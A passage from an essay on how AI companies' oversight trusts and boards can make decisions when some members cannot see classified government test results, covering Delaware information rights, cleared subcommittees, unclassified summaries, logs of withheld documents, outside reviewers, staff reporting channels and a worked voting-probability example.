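None of the three limits was written for state secrets, and no court appears to have decided how a director's rights fit with an exclusion resolution. Federal law prevails over state law, so a Delaware judge could not order a company to show classified information to an uncleared director.

The first two limits are still useful by analogy. A director who accepts exclusion from secret material on joining the board has agreed to receive less information, and a cleared committee that the board forms openly resembles a special committee. The third limit is a poor analogy because a director in a dispute with management may lose access to legal advice about it, but the dispute doesn't make any information classified.

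An excluded director therefore keeps a strong claim to everything else. If a file contains one classified page and 40 unclassified ones, the director can ask for the 40. The company would have to check whether those pages reveal the secret when read together, which officials call classification by compilation.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from a board committee or from officers. This should reassure an excluded director who worries about being sued over a decision that depended on secret information, but it doesn't help the director make a good decision.

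### Why trustees have different rights

Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company, so *Kalisman* does not give them a right to board papers. The trust has an inspection right as a stockholder, but using it takes too long for a launch decision. A more promising argument rests on the judge's statement in *Kalisman* that when everyone understands that a director acts as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director.

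A 2023 Delaware court opinion, *Hyde Park v. FairXchange*, is a closer parallel because it involved a special class of shares. The preferred stockholders could choose one director, and they chose a partner at the venture capital firm behind two funds that owned about 15% of the company. The court held that the company could not use legal privilege to deny the funds access to advice it had received while he was a director.

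Anthropic could answer that the directors its trust elects are different. Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan do not work for the trust, and independent people are elected so that they won't take instructions from whoever elected them. The more independent these directors are, the weaker the argument that they represent the trust. In any case, the argument would apply only to what a director may lawfully pass on, which excludes classified material.

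As directors of a nonprofit, members of the OpenAI Foundation's board have a right to inspect the nonprofit's own records. Those who also sit on OpenAI Group's board have a right to inspect that company's records, which contain most of the useful material. A member who sits only on the Foundation's board has to rely on the terms that Delaware and California accepted in 2025 for access to those records.

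### A cleared subcommittee

If only some trustees have clearances, the obvious arrangement is to have them handle classified matters. They read the material and report what they can to the full body, which still votes.

The trust or foundation should set up the subcommittee before any dispute arises, because a rule adopted in advance is harder to use against a particular person. In the Morgans case, the special committee formed a smaller committee of everyone except Kalisman on the afternoon he objected to the short notice. The rule should list the matters that go to the subcommittee, require at least two members where possible, and oblige those members to tell the other trustees when a classified matter affects a coming vote, unless that fact is itself classified.

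Cleared trustees need to know in advance what they may say to uncleared trustees. A recommendation without reasons ("we think this director should go") may be lawful, but it may be unlawful if uncleared trustees can work out the secret from the recommendation and its timing. The agency that owns the information can rule on standard phrases before anyone needs them.

This usually goes wrong when the uncleared trustees stop thinking for themselves. They can't test what the cleared members tell them, so they agree, and two people end up deciding for a board of five. A chair should worry if nobody has voted against the subcommittee's advice in a year, or if ordinary test reports and staffing problems have moved to the cleared session, where fewer people will see them.

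### Unclassified summaries

A summary lets the other trustees vote on something more than their colleagues' word. A company cannot declassify government information on its own authority, so the agency has to approve the text. It is better to agree on a form while there is no crisis. A useful one would cover:

- the decision that the trustees face and the date by which they must make it
- how bad the danger is, on a scale that the trustees already understand
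- how confident the testers are, and whether any of them disagree
- what management has done about it so far
- whether the cleared trustees consider the summary fair

The last item is the most important because an agency or a manager can write a summary that misleads even though every sentence is accurate. The cleared trustees have seen the original, so they can refuse to sign such a summary.

The government's notices on cryptography show how easily short summaries diverge. On December 2, three federal bodies announced that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA separately called them a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a threat may be significant without being immediate.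 But a trustee who had read only one notice might have voted differently from one who had read only the other.

A summary that arrives after the vote is useless, but the trust can easily spot a pattern of late delivery if it records the dates. It is harder to notice when a summary softens the findings. If the company described a model as dangerous after its own unclassified tests, and the summary of a government test uses the phrase "a concern", someone should ask the cleared trustees whether the government test was really more reassuring.

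### A log of what the trustees cannot see

Lawyers who withhold documents in a lawsuit normally have to list them and give a reason for each. Trustees could ask for a similar list of what is withheld from them. An entry might record that the company received a 12-page government test result on March 3, that three trustees could not see it because it was classified Secret, that the security officer made this decision, and that someone asked for a summary on March 4.

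Each entry in the log should give one of five fixed reasons: classified information, export control, legal privilege, a nondisclosure agreement with the government, or the company's own choice. The last two matter most because the trustees can ask the company to renegotiate an agreement or ask the directors to overrule a manager. Without a log, the company can cite "national security" for all five.

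When a document's existence is classified, a cleared trustee can keep a separate list of such documents in the secure room and, if the agency agrees, tell the other trustees only how many entries it has.

The people who withhold the documents also write the log of what was withheld, so they can leave things out. A cleared trustee should compare the log with the underlying files a few times a year, choosing the entries and dates without warning. An empty log is suspicious at a company that has just announced a government review of its model. A growing number of entries under "nondisclosure agreement" would suggest that the company keeps signing these agreements without asking for an exception for its overseers.

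### A cleared outside reviewer

A body with no cleared members, or with cleared members who lack technical expertise, could ask an outsider to read the classified material. The reviewer would answer a narrow question, such as whether the directors' response was reasonable given the test results. Anthropic's trust would benefit from this help because it has a gap in AI safety expertise.

One starting point is a proposal for checking the government's own work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess the process. Her candidates include centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's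 Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

A trust would need the sponsoring agency's permission to hire one of them, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The agency would also have to accept that the reviewer had a need to know. Carnegie Mellon would be an awkward choice for OpenAI, since Zico Kolter works there.

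These centres are more independent of the companies than of the government, and the Defense Department pays for much of their work. That would be awkward for Anthropic, which is in court against the department. A reviewer could be truthful and still be slow to criticise the agency that renews its contract. The trust should be suspicious if the reviewer's conclusions always match the agency's, or if a report does not mention documents the reviewer requested but did not get. The trust could ask for a reviewer whose sponsor has no dispute with the company, perhaps a national laboratory under the Department of Energy.

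### Staff and evaluators who can reach the trustees

Every arrangement described so far depends on someone knowing there is something to ask about. In 2023 OpenAI's directors learned of some problems only because employees approached them. A trust can make such contact easier by naming a person staff and outside evaluators may approach directly.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why rules on handling sensitive information need to be clear. The company announced on October 9 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on such information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.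 He replied that talking to METR was his job.

The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record does not show who is right. A company must be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, including people who care about safety, and it cannot always publish its evidence. But if employees whose work includes talking to an evaluator can lose their jobs over how they do it, their colleagues will reasonably hesitate before telling a trustee anything. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was justified.

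The company should therefore agree in writing that giving unclassified information to the named contact is authorised and not a breach of confidentiality. The OpenAI Foundation already has a right of access to the company's employees, which lets it approach them but does not by itself protect an employee who makes the first contact. Contracts with evaluators could likewise let them send the trustees their unedited findings and a list of anything the company refused to show them.

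Staff need a separate way to raise complaints that involve classified information. An employee who emails a classified document to an uncleared trustee may have committed a crime, and the trustee must not forward it to other trustees. Staff should know which trustee has a clearance and which inspector general (the official who investigates complaints inside a government agency) can receive a classified complaint.

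People will sometimes use such a channel to pursue grudges, and trustees who run an inquiry badly could expose the person who complained. It is more likely, though, that staff won't use the channel at all. If a company with thousands of employees produces no reports in a year, the staff have probably not heard of the channel or don't trust it. The trustees should also ask what later happened to those who used it, because other staff will have noticed if most of them have left.

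### Five trustees and three votes

Suppose a trust has five members. Ann and Bill hold clearances. Carol and Dan are US citizens without clearances, and Eva is a foreign national. A classified test shows that an unreleased model could help an attacker shut down a regional power grid. One of the trust's directors, who has a clearance, read the result and still pushed for release. Ann and Bill read it too and want to remove the director.

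This example assumes that removal takes three votes, however many seats are filled. Anyone applying it to Anthropic should check the trust agreement. A rule requiring a majority of the trustees in office would give the same number, since a majority of either four or five is three.

Excluding Carol, Dan and Eva leaves two informed votes, one fewer than removal requires. The removal succeeds only if at least one of the three votes for it on Ann and Bill's word.

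**Clearing Carol and Dan** gives four informed votes, so the trust can act even if one of the four disagrees. But Carol and Dan each need a sponsor, a need to know and an investigation, and the release may be three weeks away. Four of the five trustees would also then hold clearances that officials could threaten, and the rule is that cleared trustees should remain a minority. Clearing only Carol would break that rule too, because three of the five would be cleared.

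**Issuing a summary** informs all three, including Eva, as long as the summary contains no export-controlled technology. Issuing it could take days if the agency has already approved the form. If the agency refuses, the trust returns to the first option.

Invented probabilities help to compare the three. Suppose the chance that an uncleared trustee votes for removal is one in three on the word of colleagues, two in three after a good summary, and nine in ten after reading the test. Suppose also that the trustees decide independently and that every trustee who already holds a clearance votes for removal.

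| Chance of three votes for removal | All five seats filled | Dan's seat vacant | Bill's seat vacant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude the uncleared trustees | 70% | 56% | 26% |
| Clear the uncleared citizens | 99% | 93% | 87% |
| Give the uncleared trustees a summary | 96% | 89% | 74% |

With all five seats filled and no summary, removal fails only if Carol, Dan and Eva all refuse. The probability of that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, so the chance of removal is about 70%. If Bill's seat is vacant, Ann needs two of the three, and the chance falls to 26%. Losing a cleared trustee therefore lowers the chance of removal much more than losing an uncleared one, and a good summary makes up most of that loss.

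Real trustees talk to one another, so their votes would not be independent. The table also gives only the chance that the director is removed, whether or not removal is right. If Ann and Bill had misread the test, a 70% chance of removing the director would be alarming. A fair summary would help in that case too, because Carol might notice that the testers had doubts.

The rule on abstentions could matter more than any of these figures. If excluded trustees had to abstain and the trust counted only the votes cast, Ann and Bill could remove a director by themselves. With Bill's seat vacant, Ann could do it alone. A trust agreement should require three votes in favour no matter who abstains, and should not make excluded trustees abstain.

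A vacancy can also put the trust over its limit on cleared trustees. If Dan leaves, two of the remaining four trustees are cleared, but the limit for four is one. If the trust suspended Bill's clearance to comply, Ann would need two votes from three uninformed colleagues, which is the 26% case again. The trust would do better to let both trustees keep their clearances for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while it fills the seat with someone uncleared.

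For most decisions, having two cleared trustees and a summary in a form the agency has already approved seems better than clearing two more trustees. If the agency will not approve any summary before the release date, the trustees should ask the company's board to postpone the release until the agency approves one. That request reveals nothing classified, and all five trustees can see how each director responds.
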